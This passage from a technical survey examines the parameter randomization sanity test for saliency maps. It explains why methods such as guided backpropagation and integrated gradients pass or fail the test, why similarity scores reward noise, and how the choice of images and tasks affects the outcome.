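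Real activations also feed many neurons, and their contributions can cancel. A simpler argument avoids this problem for gradient × input. The relevance of φ's i-th output is φᵢ(x) × ∂g/∂φᵢ, however many neurons lie above it. Randomizing g changes the derivatives but not the activations. The maps at that layer before and after randomization therefore multiply the same activations by different derivatives, so their absolute values tend to be large in the same places.

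### The image stays fixed too

The same thing happens at the bottom of the network, where randomization leaves the image unchanged. With a black baseline, an IG map is the image multiplied, pixel by pixel, by an averaged gradient. This explains the correlation of about 0.4 that Sundararajan and Taly still found on MNIST after leaving out the black pixels. When they multiplied one image by each of two unrelated random vectors, the two products had an average correlation of 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437).

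The maps therefore changed about as much as the form of IG allows. A pixel with a value of 0.9 tends to receive a larger attribution than one with a value of 0.1, whatever the gradients are, so the maps still have a correlation near 0.42 when the gradients have nothing in common. A reader who treats zero as the ideal score on the test will mistake this correlation for partial insensitivity to the weights.

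Black pixels raise the correlation much further, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let a share z of the pixels score zero in both maps, let the scores of the rest be positive and unrelated, and give tied pixels their average rank. The rank correlation is then

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

If half the pixels are zero, the formula gives 0.86, consistent with Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, which gave more than 0.8. It gives 0.98 if 80% are zero, roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST image, and 0.48 if only 20% are. The formula also applies to pixels that score zero because φ ignores them, so a fairly small ignored area could keep the rank correlation far from zero.

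Whether the zeros are correct depends on what the map is meant to explain. IG explains the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. A pixel that is black in both cannot have caused any of that difference, so zero is the right score in every network. With a white baseline, the zeros would move to the white pixels, and the correlation would change even for the same network and image.

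Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors in their full 2018 paper. They agree that the input's structure dominates such products, especially for sparse images like these digits.

Keeping the signs removes this floor for IG. If u and v are independent random gradients with mean zero, the products xᵢuᵢ and xᵢvᵢ agree in sign half the time, and their correlation averages zero. In Sundararajan and Taly's signed maps, the scores on parts of a digit 8 flip from positive to negative as randomization proceeds, and scores that had covered whole strokes break into fragments.

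Signs help less for a method that gives few negative scores, because its signed and absolute maps are almost the same. Binder and colleagues also prove that the scores in every layer of a ReLU network sum to a positive number, even with random weights, if the logit is positive, no bias is positive, and the method passes on all the relevance it receives. The scores of individual pixels can still change sign, though.

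Plateaus also appear in other kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a top-down test on an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. The absolute rank correlation fell below 0.5 when the final classification layer was randomized, then levelled off as further layers were randomized. A component that randomization does not change would produce such a curve, but the curve alone is not enough to identify it.

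### When every layer is random

None of this explains why GBP's maps stayed the same in 2018 when the whole network was random. At that point φ is just the image, so there are no trained lower layers to discard anything. Unlike IG, GBP does not multiply by the image, but the trained and random networks still share their architecture.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed guided backpropagation (GBP) in a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. Each convolutional filter w responds to a small patch y of the image, and its neuron is active when w·y is positive. For each patch, GBP sums the active filters that have positive output weights, multiplying each filter by its weight. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all have a positive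 component along y. When many are added, their components perpendicular to y cancel, leaving a sum that points along y. The sum therefore looks like the patch, and all the patches together look roughly like the image.

The plain gradient also keeps the negative output weights. These are as common as the positive ones, so the filters cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation (GBP) produces a picture instead because it sets negative signals to zero.

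Small patches also help, because larger patches need more filters. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for accurate recovery. They tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. With a random convolutional network of 256 filters, GBP produced a recognizable cat and the plain gradient produced noise. With a random fully connected network of 4,096 hidden units, both methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional one with 64 filters.

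This account supports the verdict against GBP. The gradient is the true local response of the random network's output to each pixel, and it is noise. The cat in the GBP map comes from the photograph, through the architecture and GBP's own rule, and does not show which pixels the output depends on. Nie and colleagues also compared maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images and found GBP's maps differed far less between classes than the gradient's did.

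However, their results show that GBP's maps can change. In a random VGG-16, GBP reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while in the trained network much of the background was missing. When they loaded trained weights from the bottom up and left the later layers random, more of the background disappeared with each trained convolutional layer. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading them into the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. So GBP's maps reflect the lower layers' trained filters, much as the argument about φ would suggest, but barely depend on what the top of the network does with them.

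Convolution can also make edges stand out in a faithful map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter across a grey image, followed by a ReLU, and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active neurons. In a uniform area, the neighbouring neurons are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, and the gradient takes other values. The edges therefore appear in the map even though the network is untrained, and the map is still faithful because the gradient is exact. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacks of convolutional layers.

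Untrained networks can still extract useful features from images. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) cites an earlier proof that some convolution-and-pooling networks with random weights respond selectively to certain spatial frequencies and tolerate shifts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study in which features from a random three-layer convolutional network, the same architecture they tested on MNIST, were enough to classify digits with a 2% test error.

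Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, found that the activations of untrained convolutional networks tend to be strongest on objects. They summed the feature maps in the last convolutional stage, marked the positions above the average and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. On ImageNet, a random ResNet-50 scored 48.2% and a trained one 51.9%, while a box around the whole image scored 38.8%. Removing the random network's skip connections raised its score to 50.8%. They conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to output zero where there is little texture.

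If that holds generally, a map that follows activations would highlight the object in both the trained and the random network. But the effect varies a lot with architecture. A random VGG-16 scored 40.8%, hardly better than the whole-image box, and a random vision transformer scored 40.5%, compared with 50.9% after training. The effect also depends on ignoring the class. When Cao and Wu weighted the grids by the output layer's weights for a class, as CAM does, ResNet-50 scored 52.9% when trained and 33.8% when random. High activations on an object do not show that a particular logit depends on it.

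Randomizing every layer thus removes the trained φ from the comparison, but not the image or the architecture. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes a version of the test that randomizes the full network and checks whether the map has become more complex, which avoids the need for a similarity score. GBP would be a hard case for this version because its maps of a random VGG-16 contain more of the photograph's detail than its maps of the trained one, so they might well become more complex without being any more faithful.

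## How uninformative maps pass the test

A method can pass the parameter randomization test without explaining anything. For example, a method could read the network's weights without ever running the network. It could put the weights through a hash function, which turns data into a random-looking number that changes completely when any part of the data changes. That number would then seed a random number generator, which would give every pixel a score. The same network would always get the same map, but changing a single weight would produce an unrelated one.

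This method passes under top-down, independent and complete randomization. It also passes the companion test with shuffled labels, because training on shuffled labels produces different weights. Yet a pixel's score is unrelated to its effect on the output. The map would change even in the one-neuron example above, where doubling one set of weights and halving the next leaves every output the same.

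Few researchers would dispute that uninformative maps can pass the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy, and Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be uninformative for downstream tasks. Binder and colleagues go further and argue that some commonly used methods score well partly because of noise. They became interested in noise because gradient maps did better than GBP on the randomization test but worse on an occlusion test.

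### Why unrelated maps get the best scores

For a pair of patches, one from each map, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first depends only on the patches' means and never exceeds 1. The second is

(2c + k₂)/(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances, k₂ is a small constant, and the covariance c is positive when the two maps tend to be bright in the same places.

Theorem 1 of Binder and colleagues states that, among pairs of maps with fixed means and a covariance c of zero or more, expected SSIM is lowest in absolute value when c = 0. SSIM is the product of two factors. The first does not depend on c and the second grows with c, so the minimum is at c = 0. There the second factor equals k₂/(v₁ + v₂ + k₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the maps and k₂ is a constant. Since the first factor is at most 1, SSIM at zero covariance cannot exceed this value.

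Suppose k₂ = 0.0009, the standard value for images with brightness from 0 to 1, and both variances are 0.05. For unrelated maps, the second factor is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. For maps with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.025 and the factor is 0.0509/0.1009, or about 0.50. A method that produces pure noise after randomization therefore scores far better than one whose maps keep a correlation of 0.5 with the originals, even if the network's function stayed partly the same.

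The theorem is about expected values. In a 5 × 5 pixel window, the size Adebayo and colleagues used, the correlation between two patches of independent noise is typically about 0.2 away from zero by chance. These positive and negative deviations mostly cancel when the software averages over the whole map.

One can object that the theorem leaves out negative covariance. A map with all its signs reversed has a covariance of −0.05 with the original, and its second factor is about −0.98, far lower than noise can reach. Binder and colleagues reply that noise still gets a very small absolute value, which is true whatever other maps score. The reversed map is another problem for anyone who thinks a lower score is always better, because it contains exactly the same information as the original.

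Switching to another similarity score does not remove the problem. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance between two maps' ranks is not negative, their Spearman rank correlation is at least zero, and maps with unrelated ranks reach this minimum. They also claim that the ranks have non-negative covariance exactly when the raw scores do, but this is not true in general. The maps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100) have a large positive covariance because of the last pixel, but their rank correlation is slightly negative. The theorem still holds because it assumes non-negative covariance between the ranks themselves.

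Binder and colleagues also consider the mean squared difference between two maps, after dividing each by its root mean square. A higher value means a bigger change. If the maps' means are close to zero, the value is 2 minus twice their correlation, so identical maps score 0 and unrelated maps score 2. Unrelated maps of absolute values score lower because their means are positive. For example, two independent maps of absolute normal values score about 0.73. In experiments on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, the gradient and IG scored close to 2. Binder and colleagues call this conspicuous and suspect that noise is the cause. But two accurate maps of functions with nothing in common would also score about 2, so the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

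### How noise hides a lack of response

The scores cannot separate a method's response to randomization from its noise. In a simple model of the resulting error, each map is the sum of a signal and noise, and the noise in one map is unrelated to the signal and noise in the other. If the signal accounts for a share p of each map's variance and the correlation between the two signals is r, then the correlation between the maps is p × r, because the noise adds to the variances but not to the covariance.

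Suppose the signal in one method's maps makes up a fifth of the variance and randomization does not change it, so p = 0.2, r = 1 and the maps have a correlation of 0.2. A second method has no noise, and randomization lowers the correlation of its signal to 0.5, so p = 1, r = 0.5 and the maps have a correlation of 0.5. The first method gets the better score, even though randomization did not change its signal, the only part of its map that could explain anything.

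### The calibration in the 2018 paper

Four years before Binder and colleagues raised the objection, Adebayo and colleagues had measured what scores noise gets on their test. In an appendix, they compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random masks, and random masks with each other.

| Maps compared | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, absolute | HOG similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
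| Gradient and Gaussian noise | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| IG and Gaussian noise | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
| Gradient × input and Gaussian noise | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two masks of uniform noise | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |
| Two masks of Gaussian noise | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |

High scores are meaningful. Unrelated maps score close to zero, so a similarity of 0.8 cannot be an accident of the measure. This strengthens the case against GBP.

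The same figures weaken low scores as evidence that a method works. A method that produced a real gradient map for the trained network and Gaussian noise for every other network would get an SSIM of about 0.00027, practically the best score available. A method that produced noise for all of them would do equally well. None of the four scores distinguishes a pair of meaningless maps from a pair in which one map is real.

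A method can even score better by returning noise than by computing its map correctly. Two Integrated Gradients (IG) maps of the same digit stay positively correlated in absolute value even when their gradients are unrelated. If IG returned noise for the randomized network instead, that correlation would drop to about zero.

The calibration does not show that gradient maps are noise, because any map, even a perfect one, is unrelated to an independent random mask.

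### Gradients that resemble noise

Binder and colleagues connect the theorem to real methods using a result about how gradients behave in deep networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained ReLU networks that take one number as input and output one number. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next, an effect they call shattering.

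In a ReLU network with random weights, the gradients for two different inputs become less correlated as the network gets deeper. Each gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise. Suppose half the neurons in each layer are active for one input, and half of those are also active for a second input. Each layer then halves the share of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second. Since the weights are random and independent, only these shared paths create correlation between the two gradients. After L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

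An image classifier with shattered gradients has a gradient map that is correct only for tiny changes to the image, so a slightly different photograph of the same bird would have a quite different map. According to Binder and colleagues, this noise also affects gradient × input and, to a lesser degree, methods that average over many gradients, such as IG and SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image). They argue that this is why noisy gradient methods get the lowest SSIM values on the randomization test.

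The explanation is plausible but has gaps. Balduzzi and colleagues compare one network's gradients at different inputs, whereas the randomization test compares two networks' gradients at the same input. Their analysis also applies to untrained networks, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. Skip connections also reduce shattering. For a 100-layer ResNet with batch normalization, which keeps activations at a steady scale, they predict a correlation of about 0.1 between gradients at different inputs, and 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's correction by 0.1. All three networks on which Binder and colleagues measured squared differences near 2 have skip connections.

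One noisy map is enough to produce a low similarity, so the restriction to untrained networks matters less than it might seem. If the fully randomized network's gradient map is noise, it has no correlation with the trained network's map, whatever the trained network's map looks like. The gradient's pass is therefore weak evidence about the trained network's map, which is the one people want to use. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomizing the weights may make a network's function less smooth, depending on how researchers draw the new weights. This would add noise to the network's gradients and worsen the infidelity of the explanations.

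A defender of gradient methods can answer that gradient maps are not noise in the usual sense, because the gradient is deterministic and is exactly the network's local response to each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a linear model with random weights, whose gradient map is an image of white noise and also completely correct. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the theorem that gradient maps are meaningless. But the hash method is also deterministic, and the theorem requires only a lack of covariance, whatever its cause. The gradient differs from the hash in that it predicts the effect of small changes to the image, which the randomization test does not measure.

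The best available evidence suggests that noise contributes only modestly in practice. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This raised the gradient methods' SSIM scores most, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

### A method designed to pass

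Once a test becomes standard, researchers start designing methods to pass it. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, start from a weakness of gradient × input. They trained a network on MNIST and made maps of a handwritten 3 for several classes, and the 3 was clearly visible in every map. This structure comes from the image and has little to do with the class, so it can survive randomization.

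Gupta and Arora's remedy is to make the classes compete for pixels. This relies on completeness, meaning that a map's scores add up to the logit it explains. Gradient × input has this property in ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive λ multiplies its output by λ, and differentiating f(λx) = λf(x) with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x·∇f(x) = f(x). With biases the property holds only roughly, but for one image they tried on VGG-19, the sum of the scores rose almost linearly with the logit. They therefore treat a pixel's score in each class's map as its contribution to that class's logit.

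The algorithm computes a map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score there, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero. For example, suppose the chosen class has scores (5, 2, −1, −2) on four pixels, and two other classes have (1, 4, −3, −1) and (2, 0, 1, 0). The algorithm keeps the chosen class's first score, which is the highest for that pixel, and its last, which is the lowest. The second of its scores is lower than 4 and the third is higher than −3, so both become zero and the final map is (5, 0, 0, −2).

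On a photograph of a bird, the competitive map from VGG-19 went almost blank when any single layer was randomized, while ordinary gradient × input still showed the bird. Gupta and Arora also applied competition to LRP scores on VGG-16. The original LRP maps still showed the bird after several blocks were randomized, and competition removed much of it, though not all. They present these results only as pictures, without similarity scores.

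How blank the map is depends on the number of classes. If random weights make the scores of k classes interchangeable, the chosen class is unlikely to have the highest or lowest score at any given pixel. Gupta and Arora put the chance of a blank pixel at 1 − 1/k, but this counts only the highest scores. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the chance is closer to 1 − 2/k. About 300 of VGG-19's 150,528 input values would be kept with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with about a fifth of the pixels with MNIST's ten.

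Gupta and Arora explain why competition does not also wipe out the trained network's map. They report that a well-trained network's top logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so by completeness the chosen class has more score to distribute and wins more pixels. In their supporting simulation, a useful part of the map survives, but the chosen class has only one rival, compared with 999 in ImageNet. Their pictures of trained networks' maps are more reassuring, since these look about as good as gradient × input.

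### Whether passing made the explanation better

Gupta and Arora say only that competition "possibly" improves the maps, and passing the test is not evidence that it does. Applying their rule to a method that is useless by construction shows why. The method runs an edge detector on the image, scales the output to sum to 1, and multiplies it by each class's logit to get that class's map. The scores in each map add up to the logit, so completeness holds exactly, but the maps differ only in brightness.

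This method fails the test without competition but passes with it. The class that the trained network predicts has the highest logit, so under competition it wins every pixel on an edge, and its map is the complete edge picture. Once the output layer is randomized, the same class has only about a 2 in 1,000 chance of having the highest or lowest logit, and otherwise its map is blank. The method now passes as dramatically as Gupta and Arora's does, even though it uses the network only to determine which class won and still has no information about which pixels mattered.

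Competition can also make a map less faithful. Suppose the four-pixel example comes from a linear model, and setting the second pixel to zero lowers the chosen class's logit from 4 to 2. Gradient × input correctly gives this pixel a score of 2, but the competitive map gives it 0. Zero is also wrong if the map is meant to explain why the network preferred the chosen class to its rivals. Removing the pixel lowers the first rival's logit by 4 and the chosen class's by only 2, so the pixel counts against the chosen class in that comparison.

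Competition may still be useful, since it addresses a visible defect in the MNIST maps and might help people who need to tell similar classes apart. But showing that it helps would require a measurement on the trained network, such as covering the pixels that competition removes and recording the effect on the logits.

### Binary use and ranking use

Adebayo and colleagues never claimed that passing the test is sufficient, so examples of useless methods that pass don't undermine their justification for it. But parts of their paper can be read more broadly. For example, they list the tests among their contributions as a way of "assessing the scope and quality of explanation methods".

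In binary use, the test checks only whether the maps respond to the weights. Passing the hash method is then not an error, because its maps do depend on the weights. The same is true of competitive gradient × input and the edge detector with competition. These cases count only against treating a pass as proof of quality.

Even in binary use, the test gives a false pass to a method that ignores the network's weights but adds new random noise on every run. For example, if a program adds such noise to an edge detector's output, its maps will differ before and after randomization although no weight affects them. Several real methods use randomness, including SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, so a careful tester would first run the method twice on the same network to see how much its maps vary by chance.

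None of these arguments casts doubt on a failed test. Unrelated noise pulls similarity towards zero, so it can turn a fail into a pass but cannot cause a fail. Noise therefore cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same when the whole network was randomized.

The theorem and the evidence on shattering undermine the use of the test to rank methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), for instance, compares methods by rank correlation on 1,000 ImageNet images and states that "Lower similarity value indicates better performance". If one method scores 0.1 and another 0.3, the first may respond more strongly to the weights, or it may be noisier. In the published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn that people who tune a method's settings using its score on this test may end up selecting the settings that produce the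 most noise.

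## How the choice of images and task can make a method fail

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images, unlike noise, can make a method fail the parameter randomization test. They dispute the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation (GBP) fails the test, which the other objections do not challenge.

Yona and Greenfeld's simplest example is an MNIST digit. Only the strokes could determine the label, so a correct map for a network trained to read digits highlights the strokes. A random network may also respond mainly to the strokes, since untrained convolutional networks already pick out some structure in images. A correct map for that network would also highlight the strokes, so a method that produced correct maps for both networks would fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld call MNIST an extreme case, but they suspect a similar effect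 in ImageNet, where photographs tend to show one centered object that matches the label.

This is a better explanation for why two correct maps might overlap than for why they would be indistinguishable. A trained network should depend most on the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8, and there is no reason to expect the same of a random network. In the 2018 experiments, the plain gradient also produced different maps for the two networks on the same images. If the correct maps were the same, the gradient must have been wrong about at least one of the networks.

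### The causal reading

Yona and Greenfeld restate the test as the causal question of whether switching from a random network to a trained one changes the map. They draw a causal graph, where an arrow means that one variable influences another, with four variables: the task T (a distribution of images and labels), the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the map S. Arrows run from X and M to S because the map depends on both the image and the network. Arrows also run from T to M, because the trained network learned from the task, and from T to X, because researchers take their test images from the same data.

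A back-door path is a route from cause to effect that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. Here it is M ← T → X → S. Such paths can create misleading associations, as when older patients are both more likely to take a drug and more likely to die. The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately for each value of the common cause, here the task, and then average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

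Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The 2018 test is the special case where T covers only natural tasks.

Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. One is to read digits, and the other is to detect whether half of the digit is missing. Half of the second task's images have this defect. An intact digit is therefore twice as likely to come from the first task, so the tasks have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If GBP's map does not change for digit reading, the first term is zero, but Λ(x) still includes a third of any difference for the second task.

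The problem Yona and Greenfeld call "confounding" is better described as one of generalization. A result for digit reading may not hold for other tasks, because "trained" refers to a different network for each task. "Confounding" does not quite fit because the test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the back-door path through it. Researchers also decide for themselves whether to use the trained or the random network. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about its own causal study of how training settings, such as the choice of optimizer, affect maps. The settings were drawn at random, independently of the data, so no back-door path runs through the data.

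The formula can miss changes in the map because differences with opposite signs can cancel. If training changes the scores of two pixels by (1, −1) on one task and by (−1, 1) on another task with equal weight, Λ(x) is zero even though the map changed both times. A clear difference on a single task will usually make Λ(x) nonzero. This refutes the claim that the method ignores the weights altogether, but it does not show that the method suits any other task.

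Karimi and colleagues compared 30,000 small convolutional networks, trained on four image datasets, instead of one trained network and one random one. They measured how much each training setting changed the prediction for an image and how much it changed the saliency map. For the gradient and IG, the two effects were only moderately correlated, even among accurate networks. Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 sanity checks, did worse. Whether a method passes can therefore also depend on which networks researchers compare.

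### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks in which a trained network should look at something different from what a random one responds to.

For the first experiment, they took a random half of the MNIST images and deleted half of each digit (the lower half according to the text, the upper half according to a figure caption). They then trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones, which it did with perfect accuracy. Its GBP maps clearly differed from those of a random network with the same architecture, including on intact digits. So GBP can respond to training even on the kind of image where it failed in 2018, if the network is trained on a different task. The pictures for this experiment show only GBP, but the plain gradient's sensitivity was not in dispute.

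In the second task, each digit came with a random rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, was added, and another learned to identify the digit, both with a test accuracy of 0.99. GBP and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both methods' maps also looked different from those for a random network.

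The third task used TinyImageNet, which contains ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Yona and Greenfeld divided ten classes into two groups of five. The first group included espresso, bananas and gondolas, and the second included baboons, woks and payphones. Each new image combined a picture from each group in a random position and was labelled with the class from the first group, so an espresso paired with a baboon was labelled "espresso". They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these pairs, to a test accuracy of about 0.77. In the examples shown, GBP and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both pictures for a random ResNet-18 and for the ImageNet network before the extra training.

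These tasks are useful because the correct map is roughly known. A network cannot identify the added shape with 99% accuracy without using it. It could still depend slightly on the digit, as long as the digit rarely changes the predicted class. The correct map is less certain for the ResNet-18, which gets nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong, perhaps sometimes because it relied on the wrong picture. Covering the supposedly irrelevant object and recording the change in the logits would have tested whether the network used that object.

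Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is also almost entirely visual. They show example maps for two methods but report no similarity scores, so it is hard to judge how typical the examples are or how much the maps changed.

### Why the guided backpropagation maps changed

GBP could produce these results even if, as Nie and colleagues found, its maps reflect little beyond the filters in the lower layers. Training a small network to find rectangles also changes those filters, and further training of a ResNet-18 can change them too. GBP's maps may have changed because the lower layers had stopped passing on information about the digit or the baboon.

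A better-controlled experiment would train the lower layers once, freeze them, and add two sets of upper layers, one that identifies the shape and one that identifies the digit. The two networks would then differ only in their upper layers. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that guided backpropagation (GBP) would produce similar maps for both.

Yang and Kim (2019) had already run a larger experiment of this type and measured the results in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 images, then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good method should therefore give the object much higher scores for the object network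 than for the scene network.

GBP tended to give similar scores for both networks. In a related series of networks, a pasted dog became less and less useful for identifying the scene, but its edges stayed visible in all of GBP's maps. This counts against generalizing from Yona and Greenfeld's pictures. However, Yang and Kim also found low contrast between the two networks for the plain gradient, so their measure gives only limited support for preferring the gradient to GBP. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods.

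Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that the usefulness of guided backpropagation (GBP) depends on the fault. They trained a network on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so a good map should highlight the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps and a mask covering only the background was 0.58 for GBP and 0.62 for the gradient. A second mask, weighted by the map of the background without the animal, gave 0.82 and 0.83. These higher scores are weak evidence, because an edge detector would also match such a mask almost everywhere outside the animal. But GBP's maps hardly changed when they re-initialized the upper layers of a VGG-16, so it is a poor tool for finding that fault.

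The same study includes a useful measurement of how much the image contributes. The team took Fashion MNIST pictures and compared maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from one trained on digits. The SSIM was 0.81 for GBP and 0.70 for the gradient, so even the gradient's maps looked alike, much as Yona and Greenfeld would expect. But the rank correlation was 0.51 for GBP and about 0.001 for the gradient. The choice of image seems to explain part of GBP's similarity, and the method itself explains the rest. (GBP's rank correlation was lower, at 0.08 and 0.25, when the second network had learned birds and dogs or ImageNet.)

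### Images, text and object detectors

The type of data can also affect whether a method passes. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the top-down cascade on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tested IG with and without its final multiplication by the input.

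On images, the version of IG without the multiplication by the input looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, while the full version still showed the picture and had roughly twice the SSIM. On text, the maps from both versions changed, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the inputs are represented. For images, the multiplication puts the picture into the map. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and IG scores every number. Adding these scores to get one per piece lets positive and negative scores cancel, which removes most of the effect of the multiplication.

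One paper concludes that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images, but it scored the image maps by SSIM and the text maps by cosine similarity. The median rank correlation was near zero for both. The two classifiers also have very different architectures, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the data.

Tests on text also need a baseline for how much maps vary between equally good networks. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) gets one by training 200 text classifiers that differ only in their random seeds, keeping those with similar accuracy, and comparing their LRP maps on texts they all classify the same way. If those maps differ widely, a low similarity between a trained and a random network means much less.

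Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the test to networks that locate and name objects in everyday scenes. They scored maps for 15 images by eye, using criteria such as whether the texture changed. Guided backpropagation (GBP) scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Integrated gradients (IG) scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same detectors. They concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method.

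GBP's three scores partly reflect details of the detectors and the similarity measure. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so GBP is the same as the plain gradient there. On Faster R-CNN, GBP's maps for the randomized network had a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high even though the pattern's center moved.

### Whether a fail on ordinary images still counts

A defender of the 2018 verdict can reply that many people use saliency maps on these ordinary images. If GBP cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one on photographs of single objects, it is unfit for debugging classifiers on such photographs, even if it does well on an image of an espresso beside a baboon. This follows from Adebayo and colleagues' rule about invariances.

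The reply is strong if the correct maps for the two networks differ. If the correct maps are the same for an image, no correct method could tell the networks apart on that image, and the user needs another image or another tool. Checking the predictions is often easier. In a study with 54 participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that people rejected a classifier with a re-initialized top layer because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its maps.

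Yona and Greenfeld accept that a saliency method must depend on the network to be useful for debugging. They conclude that this requirement, when carefully applied, may be too weak to separate existing methods, since GBP and the plain gradient both meet it on their tasks. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is consistent with this conclusion. The maps from all ten methods it tested changed to some degree under randomization, and no method performed best across all four combinations of dataset and network.

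Whether the requirement is too weak depends on how many tasks a method has to pass. GBP passes if one task is enough, but fails if it has to respond on every task a user cares about and those include the 2018 tasks. Yona and Greenfeld favor comparing methods task by task, using partly artificial images for which the answer is known.

There seems to be no published replication of Yona and Greenfeld's experiments and no direct reply from the 2018 team. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist for reporting saliency maps lists GBP's failure in its table of methods. New papers still mostly test on ordinary photographs. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses 32 pictures of pets. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet images and reports a correlation of 0.278 between its new method's maps before and after complete randomization,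 with almost no overlap between the regions selected. Images with a single object should increase similarity, so Yona and Greenfeld's argument would matter if the method had failed, but it does not undermine this result.

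## Disagreement with other measures of faithfulness

Binder and colleagues' critique started from a conflict between the randomization test and a test of the trained network. Guided backpropagation (GBP) and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse under top-down randomization than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG), but substantially better in an occlusion test on the same networks. If low similarity under randomization marked a good explanation, the methods that scored well on the randomization test should also have done well in the occlusion test.

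### The occlusion experiment

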